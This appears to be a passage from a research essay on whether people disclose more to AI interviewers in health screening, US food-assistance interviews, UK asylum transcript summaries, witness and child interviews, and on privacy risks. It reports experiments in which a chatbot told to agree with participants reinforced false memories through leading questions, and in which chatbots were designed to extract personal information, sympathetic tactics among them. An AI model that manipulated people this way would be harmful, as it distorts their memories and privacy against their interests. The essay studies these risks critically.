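The software first has to recognise that this answer is urgent. Each PHQ-9 answer scores from 0 to 3, and clinics commonly treat a total of 10 or more as a sign of probable depression. Her last answer scores 3, but if she plays down the rest and scores 1 on four other questions, her total is only 7. A program that alerts staff based on the total would classify her as a mild case, so it needs a separate rule for the last question. If she instead types "they'd all manage fine without me" to a language-model interviewer, the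 model has to interpret this correctly and keep it in the summary.

Next, the alert has to reach someone. It may sit in a shared inbox until Monday, or go to a doctor who is on leave. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely managed hospital study. Even there, clinicians reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they hadn't had a chance to read the AI's transcript or summary before the appointment. Staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. When a trainee doctor saw the patient, the transcript went to the trainee but not to the supervising doctor.

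The clinician then has to reach the claimant and ask about her answer. She may not pick up, or she may say she is fine, just as 24 women in the partner-violence study told the computer something they didn't tell the professional. If the clinician takes her denial as a correction, he might close the case. It would be safer to tell her that he has read her answer and ask what was happening when she wrote it.

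Finally, the service must have help to offer. If the software, the alert, the clinician's call and the offer of help each work nine times in ten, only about 66 of every 100 disclosures will lead to help (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656). If patients were more candid, more of them would get help, but more would also ask for it and hear nothing back.

A claimant who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may think it has alerted someone. If nobody reads the alert and she would otherwise have called a friend or a crisis line, she could end up worse off than if the chatbot had never asked. Any service that asks about suicide therefore needs someone to respond, and should tell people before they answer how soon to expect a response and whom to call in an emergency.

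Some medical chatbots have much closer supervision. Brodeur and colleagues describe two examples, Therabot and Mo. Staff monitor all of Therabot's responses and contact patients when there is an immediate safety concern, and a physician must rate Mo's replies within 15 minutes. In Brodeur and colleagues' own study, a physician watched every conversation live and had instructions to interrupt if the patient seemed likely to harm themselves or others.

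Live supervision may make people less willing to tell a machine about embarrassing subjects. In the virtual-human experiments, people feared judgement less when they thought nobody was watching. A suicidal patient may confide in a chatbot because she thinks nobody is watching, but she is safest if somebody is monitoring her answers. None of these clinical studies measured how many people hold back when a service tells them that a clinician will see an urgent answer immediately.

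### The NHS self-referral chatbot

People in England can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, which treats anxiety and depression. Many of its services use an online form for this. Some have added Limbic, a chatbot that asks for the same kind of information, adapts its clinical questions to the person and responds sympathetically. It attaches the answers, including a PHQ-9 score, to the person's record for a clinician to use in the assessment.

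Habicht and colleagues studied Limbic's effect on referrals in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (2024). They compared 14 services that adopted Limbic with 14 that kept an online form, as The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* explains. They matched the services on earlier referral numbers, recovery rates and waiting times, then counted referrals in the three months before and after the launch.

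| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services that adopted Limbic | 30,690 | 36,070 | 17.5% |
| Matched services with a form | 30,425 | 32,240 | 6.0% |

The study reports a 15% increase in referrals with Limbic, but this figure is the increase as a share of the later total instead of the earlier one. If the Limbic services had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have received about 32,500 referrals, roughly 3,500 fewer than they did. That difference is the best estimate of the chatbot's effect. Waiting times didn't change significantly compared with the matched services. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign services to adopt Limbic, and the services that adopted it may also have been making other improvements or advertising themselves more.

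The increase was larger among people from ethnic minorities and especially large among non-binary people. Patients could also leave comments at the end, and the researchers used software to sort 42,332 comments into themes. In positive comments, patients said that the chatbot was convenient, gave them hope, helped them realise they needed treatment, or involved no human. Others said they wanted urgent support or had expected support sooner. The comments averaged only 51 characters, as The Mental Elf points out, so they give little detail about why patients felt that way.

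Sin (2024), in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, notes that the standard online form didn't involve a human either, so the absence of one may not explain the extra referrals. She suggests that the chatbot may have seemed "alongside" people as they worked through a long list of difficult questions, and that many might otherwise have given up. Habicht and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which people rated Limbic as better to use than a form or a simpler chatbot without AI, but the participants were only imagining that they needed a referral.

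The service data measure how many people came forward, but they can't show whether each person disclosed more. Suppose 1,000 people complete a referral form and 300 of them report suicidal thoughts. With a chatbot, 1,175 people complete a referral. If the same 30% report suicidal thoughts, the service will record about 353 cases instead of 300, even though nobody has become more candid. If the extra 175 people are less ill and only 10% of them report such thoughts, the number of cases will still rise, to about 318, but the share of patients reporting them will fall to 27%. To find out whether a chatbot changes what people say, researchers would have to assign people to the chatbot or the form after they had decided to seek help, then compare their answers.

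For someone who would never have asked for help, coming forward may matter more than giving a fuller answer. Sin asks what happened to these patients after the referral, because more referrals could merely move the bottleneck to a later stage of treatment. A benefit agency should ask the same about a chatbot that increases applications. The number of applications doesn't show whether the extra applicants are eligible people who were too ashamed to speak to an official or people who applied because it was easy.

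### AI history-taking with real patients

The hospital study by Brodeur and colleagues used Google's AMIE, a research system that interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. In 2025, 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston completed a text conversation with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE based its questions on the possible diagnoses and the information still missing, then summarised the patient's answers and invited corrections.

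AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases the researchers analysed, and its first suggestion was right in 55. Reviewers who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinic's doctors, nurse practitioners and trainees. The clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective, though the clinicians had examined the patients and had access to AMIE's transcripts.

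These results show diagnostic skill, and diagnosing a sore throat or a swollen knee doesn't require much candour from the patient. AMIE could score well even if a patient hid something important. Three doctors established the final diagnosis by reading each patient's medical records eight weeks later, and in 52 cases no diagnostic test had confirmed it. Suppose a man's stomach pain comes from drinking, but he tells both AMIE and his doctor that he hardly drinks. Both might diagnose indigestion, his doctor would record that in his chart, and AMIE's diagnosis would count as correct.

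The study also had no group of patients who gave the same history to a human first, so it can't show whether patients told AMIE more. Every patient knew a physician was watching. Some of the 20 patients interviewed afterwards described AMIE as free of the intimidation they often felt in clinics. But fewer than half of the patients surveyed thought it would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors playing patients had rated earlier versions higher on trust, perhaps because they weren't disclosing their own medical information.

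Two of the 114 people who began a conversation wanted to discuss something other than the problem on their chart. One concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, and the researchers excluded both patients because the study's rules didn't allow these subjects. The patients may have found it easier to raise these concerns with AMIE than with the clinic's booking staff, or the staff may have recorded them wrongly. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. That is reassuring for ordinary complaints, although with only 100 conversations the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. It is very weak evidence of safety for suicidal patients, because the study tried to exclude anyone with a mental health complaint.

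The same problem affects a larger trial of an AI that helps people prepare for appointments. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) analysed 866 conversations with 802 US adults who used Google's health app. They excluded people known to be pregnant or to have a mental disorder or sexually transmitted infection, and later removed conversations in which people discussed symptoms of those conditions. The data therefore lacked many of the subjects that people find hardest to tell a doctor about.

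In that trial, 73.8% of those who rated a structured assistant felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who rated a basic chatbot running on the same language model. Clinicians also judged the structured assistant's preparation to be more comprehensive, but they saw only the conversation, so they could tell whether the AI had failed to ask about alcohol but not whether the patient had lied about it. The patients' and clinicians' ratings weren't significantly correlated, so a patient's sense that the conversation went well may be a poor guide to its quality.

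Tao and colleagues (2026), whose work Basu discusses in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use a history-taking chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or see a specialist without it. This design could also test candour, because if patients using the chatbot alone reported more drinking than those helped by staff, the helper's presence would be the likely reason. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* mentions an ongoing nationwide randomised study with Included Health, a healthcare company, that could allow similar comparisons.

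Newer versions of AMIE could also affect candour in ways that text studies can't predict. Palepu (2026), a research lead on the project, describes one that holds video consultations and interprets visible and audible signs, such as the way someone walks or a cough. It could detect slurred speech, which typed answers wouldn't show. But patients who know that a camera is on may feel watched. So far, the researchers have reported only simulated consultations with this version.

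### What patients stand to lose

In a survey experiment reported in *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine having conditions such as anaemia or an eating disorder and using an AI chatbot to understand them. Most weren't eager to share personal information with the chatbot, and their average willingness was 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. Willingness was about the same for more and less sensitive conditions, though people were very slightly less inclined to use the chatbot at all for the sensitive ones.

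This seems to conflict with the finding of So, Sussman and Yang that people prefer an AI adviser when a financial problem is embarrassing. But the Dutch participants weren't choosing between a chatbot and a human. They were also rating how likely they would be to share things like "your medical data", a phrase that may have made them think more about data leaks than about being judged. And they were imagining an illness that many of them had never had, so people worried about a real illness might answer differently.

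People who saw more benefits in using the chatbot were considerably more willing to share information with it, while perceived risks had a weaker association with willingness. This fits the idea that patients will disclose a lot if they expect disclosure to help them. But disclosure can also harm them. A man who tells his doctor about his blackouts may get the epilepsy treatment he needs, but he may also lose his driving licence, and his job if he drives for a living. A heavy drinker who admits it could get help, then pay more for life insurance if the insurer reads her medical records. Soldiers may worry that what they disclose will affect their careers.

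Some experts fear that routine screening for partner violence could lead to the removal of a woman's child or reprisals by her partner, according to MDedge. Researchers in the 2009 trial found no sign that screening harmed women, but they followed only women who had disclosed violence, and those with the most to fear may have denied it on the questionnaire.

Patients may also give inaccurate answers to influence what treatment they get. Someone on a long waiting list might exaggerate her symptoms to be seen sooner. Someone else might hide suicidal thoughts because she fears that a talking-therapy service will turn her away as too ill, or that a doctor will send her to hospital.

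A machine interviewer can make a disclosure riskier for the patient by recording it in full. A doctor who hears about a patient's drinking may write only "alcohol discussed" in the notes, whereas an AI interviewer may save every word. If the disability claimant tells her clinic's chatbot that she drinks a bottle of wine before her cash shifts, she may get help with her drinking. But if the benefit agency later obtains her medical records, it will also learn that she works for cash.

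## Benefit, asylum and witness interviews: official records and experiments

Some benefit agencies already have machines question claimants, but mainly to find out whether anything has changed since a human last interviewed them. Humans still conduct the interviews used to decide whether someone gets food assistance or asylum. AI is also taking on work around the interview, such as checking files and summarising transcripts. Software can therefore leave out some of what an applicant told a human interviewer before anyone makes a decision.

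### Voice agents in US food assistance

About 36 million Americans get help buying food through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees the programme and the states run it. Between interviews, many households must periodically report changes in their circumstances. USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lists several voice agents that collect this information, and Dutchess County, New York (2026) describes a related system it is piloting.

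| Place | What the machine collects | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Spoken answers to the periodic report | Software turns the speech into text and accepts the report |
| Georgia | Changes of address and household members | The agent flags the case for a state worker |
| Kentucky | Spoken answers to the periodic report, and a spoken signature | The agent processes the report if nothing has changed, and otherwise creates a task for a worker |
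| Dutchess County | Spoken confirmation that the client understands her rights and duties | Staff finish their notes on the interview they have just held |

Kentucky's agent comes closest to an official interview, because it can process a report without a worker if the household reports no changes. Suppose the disability claimant lives in Kentucky and also gets SNAP. If she says nothing has changed, which is also the quickest way to end the call, the agent processes her report and her benefit continues. If she mentions her cash work, a worker will review her case and may reduce her benefit.

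Two earlier findings suggest that this could be a problem. When they stood to gain, people misreported more coin flips to a recorded voice than to a person, and some participants in the KwaZulu-Natal trial knew that certain answers led to more questions. But a false "no change" can also be an honest mistake. Someone whose hours vary every week may not know whether her income counts as changed, and a worker would probably ask her about it. A state could measure both problems by randomly assigning households to the voice agent, a worker or a form, then comparing their reports with payroll records. USDA's list includes no such results.

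Shame can also cost SNAP applicants money. Many adults must work or train to keep their benefits for more than three months, unless they are exempt. USDA's *State SNAP Interview Toolkit* (2023) warns that some grounds for exemption, such as pregnancy, homelessness and being mentally unfit for work, may not be clear from the application. A man who is too embarrassed to mention his depression could lose his food assistance because he seems able to work. A machine might help him, as the Zimbabwean reports of hunger suggest, but only if it asks about his health. An agent that asks only whether anything has changed would miss a depression he has had for years.

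### Who may conduct the interview

In a SNAP applicant's main interview, called the certification interview, an official reviews her circumstances before deciding whether she is eligible. Only state employees hired under a merit system may conduct it. This system is meant to ensure that officials are hired for their ability and can decide cases without political pressure. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, trace the requirement to a 1977 law. The current regulation bars "volunteers and other non-State agency employees" from conducting certification interviews or certifying applicants.

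It's unclear how a rule about employees applies to software. Ho and colleagues describe a USDA-commissioned study that interpreted the regulation as requiring a worker to make the "final decision" on every case, although that phrase isn't in the regulation. On that reading, a state might let an AI ask the questions as long as a person decided the claim. But the regulation restricts who can hold the interview as well as who can make the decision, so having a person decide the claim may not be enough.

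States have to notify USDA about major changes such as the Kentucky agent, and they need advance approval for AI that goes beyond the listed examples. A state must explain how it will limit bias, how the system will affect privacy and access to benefits, and how it will audit individual actions when someone appeals. It must also have a plan for monitoring accuracy. USDA doesn't specifically ask whether people will answer the machine differently, so a state could show that its system transcribes answers correctly without finding out whether they are true.

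USDA's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (May 2026) invites states to apply to run demonstration projects in which "non-merit personnel" carry out certification work. It doesn't mention AI, and the term most obviously covers contractors' employees, but a state could try to argue that software qualifies too.

There is no public sign that USDA has approved an AI system to conduct a certification interview, though one may exist, because approvals can be hard to trace. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the ACLU of Michigan was still trying to find out whether the state had followed the federal approval process for an AI system already in use. That system looks for errors in SNAP cases before staff approve them. StateScoop's *Code For America partners with Anthropic on AI tools for SNAP caseworkers* describes a planned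 use in which AI would help staff review documents and answer policy questions.

In Dutchess County, a system called EVA is used after a worker has finished asking the interview questions. EVA reads out the client's rights and responsibilities in her preferred language, and she confirms aloud that she understands. More than 900 clients had done this by early August 2026. Federal guidance lets states play a recorded explanation if the client can also ask a worker questions. But her spoken "yes" doesn't prove that she understood, and people tend to agree with chatbots that ask them to confirm something. If she later failed to report her cash work, the county would have a recording of her accepting a duty that she may not have understood.

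Unemployment insurance has gone further. Ho and colleagues cite 2012 federal guidance acknowledging that some states let automated systems decide certain issues, such as whether a claimant was available for work, solely from the claimant's own answers. An adjudicator had to step in unless the facts led to only one conclusion. Because those facts were the claimant's own answers, someone who knew which answers were acceptable could get a favourable decision without speaking to anyone. Guidance from 2021 reserves such decisions for merit staff, which Ho and colleagues note seems to conflict with the 2012 guidance. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that New Hampshire is now working with Google's Gemini model on how people submit information when they start a claim.

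AI that checks files could affect what people are willing to tell an interviewer. Blake writes that Michigan's system reviewed 17,500 SNAP cases in three months and officials haven't disclosed how often it wrongly flags a case. If a claimant corrects the month she left her last job from March to June, her record becomes more accurate but now contains a contradiction that software might flag. An applicant who hears that corrections cause delays has a reason to stick to her first answer.

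### Telephone and face-to-face disability assessments

The nearest comparison of interview methods in a benefits system comes from Britain, where assessments for personal independence payment (PIP), a disability benefit, can take place by telephone or in person. A health professional who works for a private contractor asks the questions in either case, so any difference between the two would show the effect of distance, not of replacing the human interviewer.

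The Department for Work and Pensions ordered an audit of telephone assessments after reviewing the case of a claimant who had died or suffered serious harm. According to Disability News Service's *Information Commission orders DWP to release secret report* (2026), the claimant's telephone assessment had fallen below the required standard, and the official who decided the claim had not considered all the evidence. The official could have made the same mistake after a face-to-face assessment, so the case can't show that the telephone was to blame.

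The government audit, completed in March 2021, found the quality checks on telephone assessments "adequate and effective". The department published it only when ordered to. Disability News Service's *DWP forced to release report that includes ‘outrageous’ revelation* (2026) reports that campaigners distrust the audit because the health professionals who carried out the routine checks were on secondment from the companies whose reports they were checking, and because those companies could challenge the results.

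Even fully independent checkers would have struggled to find out whether claimants disclosed less by telephone. An assessment report contains what the assessor wrote down, so a checker reading a sample of reports can spot a missing explanation but not a symptom the claimant never mentioned. Detecting an unmentioned symptom would take medical records or a second interview. Disability News Service's account of the audit includes no comparison of what claimants disclosed by telephone and in person.

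Telephone assessors also miss things that people don't put into words. In person, an assessor may see that a claimant who says "I manage" needs both hands to lift a cup, but a telephone assessor can only hear the answer. The SNAP toolkit warns that identifying physical or mental unfitness for work can be harder by telephone, and suggests giving staff a full list of exemptions or scripted questions about them. A text chatbot would remove the voice as well. People who play down their difficulties may therefore do worse with a machine interviewer, even if they are slightly more candid with it.

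### Why asylum seekers disclose late

Officials who interview asylum seekers ask them to describe the worst things that have happened to them, often at a first meeting and through an interpreter. Bögner, Herlihy and Brewin (2007), in *Impact of sexual violence on disclosure during Home Office interviews*, questioned 27 refugees and asylum seekers in Britain about these interviews. Most had found it difficult to disclose personal information. Those who had suffered sexual violence reported more difficulty than those who had suffered other violence. They also had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, felt more shame, and were more likely to have dissociated during the interview.

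Dissociation is a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings. A person in this state may go blank or describe a rape in a flat voice, and an official could mistake either for evasion. The study is small and relies on people's memories of their interviews, so it can't show how often this happens. But it gives two separate reasons for silence, since shame makes someone unwilling to tell an official what happened and dissociation can leave them unable to.

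Memory can make accounts inconsistent even when people are trying to tell everything. In *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* (2002), Herlihy, Scragg and Turner interviewed Kosovan and Bosnian refugees twice about the same events. The refugees already had permission to stay in Britain, so they had no obvious reason to invent anything, yet their accounts often changed. Peripheral details changed more than central ones. Among people with severe post-traumatic stress, discrepancies increased with the time between interviews.

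An asylum seeker in Britain usually has a short screening interview, then a longer one. Suppose a woman says at the first interview that soldiers detained and beat her, and adds at the second that they raped her. The official may suspect that she added the rape to strengthen her claim. Many applicants have no documents or witnesses, so officials often decide whether to believe them mainly by checking whether their accounts are consistent.

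How much a late disclosure should count against her depends on how often true and invented accounts each arrive late:

Weight of lateness = share of invented accounts that come late ÷ share of true accounts that come late

If half of true accounts and half of false ones come late, the ratio is 1 and lateness is no evidence either way. An official who believes that only 10% of true accounts come late will get a ratio of 5 and treat the delay as strong evidence of lying. Bögner and colleagues' findings suggest that such an official would be badly wrong about sexual violence. In a 2014 case known as *A, B and C*, the Court of Justice of the European Union similarly ruled that authorities can't disbelieve an applicant merely because he didn't reveal his homosexuality at the first opportunity.

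A machine interviewer might lead people to make some of these disclosures earlier. It could spare the woman from describing a rape in front of an official, or an interpreter from her own community. The same arithmetic also shows a possible harm. If the machine cut the share of true accounts that come late from 50% to 20%, while the share for invented accounts stayed at 50%, the ratio would rise from 1 to 2.5. Officials would then have better grounds for doubting anyone who still disclosed late, including women whom the machine hadn't helped.

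A machine may also be worse at handling dissociation. A good human interviewer who sees an applicant stare at the wall can offer a break. A text system would detect only a slow reply, and might ask the question again. If a machine drew out more accounts of violence, some might be false, as with benefit claimants' symptoms.

### How the Home Office summarises interviews

In Britain, human officials conduct asylum interviews, but a language model now summarises the transcripts. The interior ministry, the Home Office, rolled out the tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* by Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights. The group identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

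Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. In the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with AI summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript than a comparison group, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The quality of decisions was similar in both groups.

Specialists checked every summary in the pilot before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot couldn't show how a bad summary affects a decision. The evaluation reports that 23% of users weren't fully confident in the summaries. Critics often quote this figure, but it appears to represent only six people, since 26 answered the survey.

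Specialists check very few summaries in live use. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports results that Open Rights Group collected from checks between April and July 2026.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Failed the first check | 9% | 22% |
| Failed a second check | Not reported | 30 of 56 |

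Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, adds that 139 of the 203 summaries passed the first review and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Summaries that fail or raise a concern go to a second review, so the failures from the two reviews overlap and shouldn't be added together. The share of summaries unfit for use was 15% (30 of 203) if the second review is more reliable, or 22% (45 of 203) if the first is.

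Either figure is higher than the pilot's 9%, but reviewers may have applied different standards. In the pilot, missing information was enough to get a summary removed. Illingworth explains that reviewers using the live marking form score whether a summary includes the most important facts, but a low score doesn't by itself make it fail. A summary fails if it is factually inconsistent or no use for getting to know the case. Reviewers could decide that a summary with a glaring omission was useless, but they might pass it if it was fluent and otherwise accurate.

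Suppose the woman finally describes the rape on page 34 of her transcript. The summary correctly mentions her detention and the beatings but leaves out the rape. It could pass the check even though it lacks the fact that was hardest for her to disclose and may matter most to her claim. If she said the soldiers held her for two weeks and the summary records two days, the official may wrongly conclude that she contradicted her screening interview and find her less credible. Johari (2026) argues that the tool reconstructs an applicant's account instead of retrieving it, and does not mark where the new version departs from the original.

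The official safeguard is a requirement that officials read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, stated it in a parliamentary answer, *Asylum*, and described the tool as an aid. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved came from time spent reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only if officials read the summary in place of some of the transcript. That doesn't quite follow, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster. But if the summary leaves out a rape, that reader may also skim the account of it on page 34.

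Even if caseworkers read the transcript, they don't have to check the summary against it, as Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions*. The summaries in the pilot didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from, which makes checking slow. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a feedback inbox, but Illingworth found that the inbox had received only seven reports in four months.

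The woman is the person most likely to notice that the rape is missing from the summary, but she can't see the summary. The Home Office also doesn't tell applicants that it uses AI on their cases. Applicants who don't know about the tool can't hold anything back because of it, so any harm it does comes after the interview. If they learn about it, some may repeat their most important facts in the hope that the software keeps them, and others may say less.

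Losses of this kind could cancel the benefit of a better interviewer. Suppose that 50 of 100 survivors of sexual violence disclose it to a human official, who reads every word they say. With a machine interviewer, 60 disclose it, but the summary leaves the violence out in 15% of those cases and nobody notices. Officials would then learn about 51 survivors, only one more than before, even though ten more had described the violence.

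The independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration may investigate the Home Office's asylum tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections. A useful inspection would compare a random sample of summaries with their transcripts and count omitted disclosures separately from other errors.

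### How a leading question does its damage

Interviewers can also add false details to a record. A leading question suggests its own answer or takes for granted something the witness hasn't said. "Which hand was he holding the gun in?" assumes there was a gun. To answer, the witness pictures the man's hands, and the picture now includes a gun. When she recalls the scene a week later, she may remember the picture without remembering that the gun came from the question.

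In a 1974 experiment, Loftus and Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and another 50 how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. They didn't ask the other 50 about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. The choice of verb had changed what some people remembered. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those who weren't asked about speed.

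Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot can do the same in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*. They showed 200 people a video of an armed robbery. Some then answered questions from a survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot that used a language model, while a control group skipped this step. Five of the questions were misleading. One implied that the robbers had arrived by car when they had come on foot.

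The language-model chatbot misled people in 36% of their answers to these questions. People who spoke with it formed 1.7 times as many false memories as those who took the survey and more than three times as many as the control group. A week later the number had barely fallen, and they were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

The likely reason is that the chatbot responded to the answers. The researchers had instructed it to agree with participants and reinforce what they said. A participant who guessed that there was a camera near the robbers' car would be told she was right, in a sentence that mentioned the car again. The survey included the same misleading question but didn't respond to the answer.

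The experiment shows what happens when a language model asks leading questions and confirms the answers, behavior a careful designer would forbid. It doesn't show how often a well-instructed model would do this unprompted. It also didn't include a human interviewer who behaved the same way, so it can't show that a machine is worse than a person. But the risk is plausible, since the bot that Zhang and colleagues tested also sometimes endorsed students' opinions.

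An older experiment, reported in *Eyewitnesses are misled by human but not robot interviewers* (Bethel, Eakin and colleagues, 2013), points in the opposite direction. False information reduced the accuracy of people's memories when a human interviewer supplied it, but not when a robot did. Perhaps people didn't expect a robot to know anything about the crime. A fluent chatbot may seem better informed, and Chan's chatbot also told people they were right. If that explanation is right, a machine is most likely to distort a witness's memory when she trusts it, and fluent conversation may increase that trust.

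Benefit interviewers can mislead people in the same way. The SNAP toolkit tells staff to ask "What is your current living situation?" instead of "Are you currently homeless?" It also recommends paraphrasing applicants' answers without adding details. A language model would add a detail if it paraphrased "my back's bad in the mornings" as "so you can't get dressed without help." The claimant may accept it because she's tired or because it helps her claim, and after several repetitions she may come to believe it.

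### Interviewing children

Children are especially suggestible, and in abuse cases a child's account may be the only evidence. Guidelines therefore call for interviewers to use open invitations, such as "Tell me what happened", and to avoid suggesting answers. Human interviewers often struggle to do this consistently, so a language model that reliably follows the guidelines could be useful.

In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers in interviewing children about a witnessed mock-event*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed 78 children aged 6 to 8 a video containing behaviour that someone could mistake for abuse. They randomly assigned 40 children to questions from ChatGPT and 38 to a human interviewer. An adult researcher put ChatGPT's questions to the children.

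The model asked fewer questions, but a similar share of them followed the guidelines. Both kinds of interview produced about the same amount of correct information, so the model elicited more correct information per question. It also elicited less false information in total. The rate of false information per question didn't differ, which suggests that the total was lower mainly because the model asked fewer questions. For example, if one question in ten produces a false detail, an interview with 40 questions will contain about four false details, and one with 20 will contain about two.

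Stopping sooner could also mean missing something. The human interviewers asked more follow-up questions to work out what the children had seen. The extra questions brought no clear gain here, but these children had no reason to hide anything. A child who is afraid of a parent may say nothing important until late in the interview, if at all. The human interviewers were also untrained, so this comparison doesn't show that the model can match a specialist.

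The children spoke to a person in both groups, so the experiment compares only who chose the questions. It can't show whether a child would tell a machine about abuse more readily. It suggests a safer arrangement, in which a model proposes the next question and a trained adult decides whether to ask it. The adult can reject a leading question before the child hears it and can notice if the child is upset.

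### Testing an AI agent on real claims

No published study appears to have measured what people disclose to an AI agent in a real benefit or asylum claim. The closest studies are the Dutch fraud survey, which used a basic computer program and promised confidentiality, and the Philippine hiring experiment, which had no reported check on whether applicants told the truth.

SNAP may be the easiest place to start, because USDA requires a "robust evaluation" of demonstration projects that depart from the programme's governing law. A state could randomly assign applicants to be interviewed by an AI agent or a worker, with the same core questions and the same notice about who will read the answers. With applicants' permission, researchers could check reported earnings against payroll records and reported illnesses against medical records. A worker would still need to review every AI interview, so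 that no applicant lost food assistance because the AI had asked a bad question.

Asylum claims are much harder to check, since there is rarely an independent record of what happened in detention. Researchers could instead measure when applicants first disclose sexual violence or torture, and how many of those disclosures reach the official who decides the claim. They would need clinicians available during the interviews, and a guarantee that taking part, dropping out or disclosing something later to a person would not count against an applicant's credibility.

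## Privacy and compulsion: oversharing experiments and the law

A benefit claimant who tells a machine the truth can end up worse off. In recent experiments, how private people felt was a poor predictor of how much they disclosed. The law also protects much less of what people tell an agency's machine than they might expect.

### Editing the transcript afterwards

Li and colleagues tested whether people would take details back if they could. They had a chatbot interview 188 US adults about using AI in job interviews. Discussing this can feel like admitting to cheating. Afterwards, one group submitted their transcripts unchanged, a second could edit them freely, and a third could edit them with software that underlined identifying details. With one click, people in the third group could swap a name for a placeholder or make a detail vaguer, such as changing "I graduated in 2020" to "I graduated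 recently".

| | No editing | Free editing | Editing with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in identifying details after editing | None | Up 2.6% | Down 41.2% |
| People who removed identifying details | None | 22.6% | 71.2% |
| Identifying details per message at the end | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Average answer quality, from 0 to 8 | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.95 |

The last group's low final figure probably exaggerates the suggestions' effect. A 41.2% cut to 0.107 details per message implies a starting point of about 0.18, so this group had apparently given fewer details than the others before editing. The cut is still large, and it didn't make the answers noticeably less useful.

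People who edited without help mostly did so for reasons other than privacy. Of their 24 classified edits, seven added new information, seven fixed typing or formatting, and three changed an answer. Yet they felt about as much in control of their privacy as people who received suggestions.

Li and colleagues conclude that oversharing is common in chatbot interviews, but they counted identifying details, and sharing one isn't necessarily oversharing. The chatbot asked about people's education and jobs, so someone who named her university was answering the question. The study also had no human interviewer for comparison. People were willing to remove details once the software flagged them, which suggests that they saw no need to share them, though some may have just accepted whatever the software proposed.

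Everyone in the two editing groups also agreed to give the researchers the original transcript, though they could have refused and still been paid. The researchers therefore still received the details that participants had removed.

A benefit agency would have to decide what purpose editing a transcript should serve. The disability claimant should be able to remove three paragraphs about her brother's drug conviction, which have no bearing on her claim, but the agency needs her employer's name. If the agency keeps the original, an official might also treat a deleted sentence about cash work as an attempt to hide something. Editing would protect her much better if she did it before the agency received the transcript.

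### Chatbots designed to collect personal data

Some chatbots could be designed to collect personal details. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to chat with either an ordinary chatbot or one built to draw out such details. Some of the malicious chatbots asked bluntly, some gave useful help before asking, and some offered sympathy and reassurance. The researchers told participants the study's real purpose afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

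All three designs collected more personal information than the ordinary chatbot. The blunt and helpful designs collected more than the sympathetic one, although the paper's introduction describes the sympathetic one as the most effective. But people saw less privacy risk in the sympathetic design than in the other two, and they trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot.

People who used the sympathetic chatbot were also less likely to say they had given it false information. A sympathetic chatbot may therefore collect fewer details than a blunt one, but more accurate ones. That would give both honest and dishonest agencies a reason to use it.

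More than 90% of people using the designed chatbots disclosed something personal, compared with 24% of people offered a voluntary form before their chat. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the form asked for everything at once and people had little to gain by answering. Still, it suggests that people who would leave a question blank on a form may answer it in conversation.

The participants in this experiment didn't depend on the chatbot's approval for basic expenses such as rent. A claimant dealing with an agency might be warier than they were, or might answer every question because she thinks she has to.

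### Promises about storage

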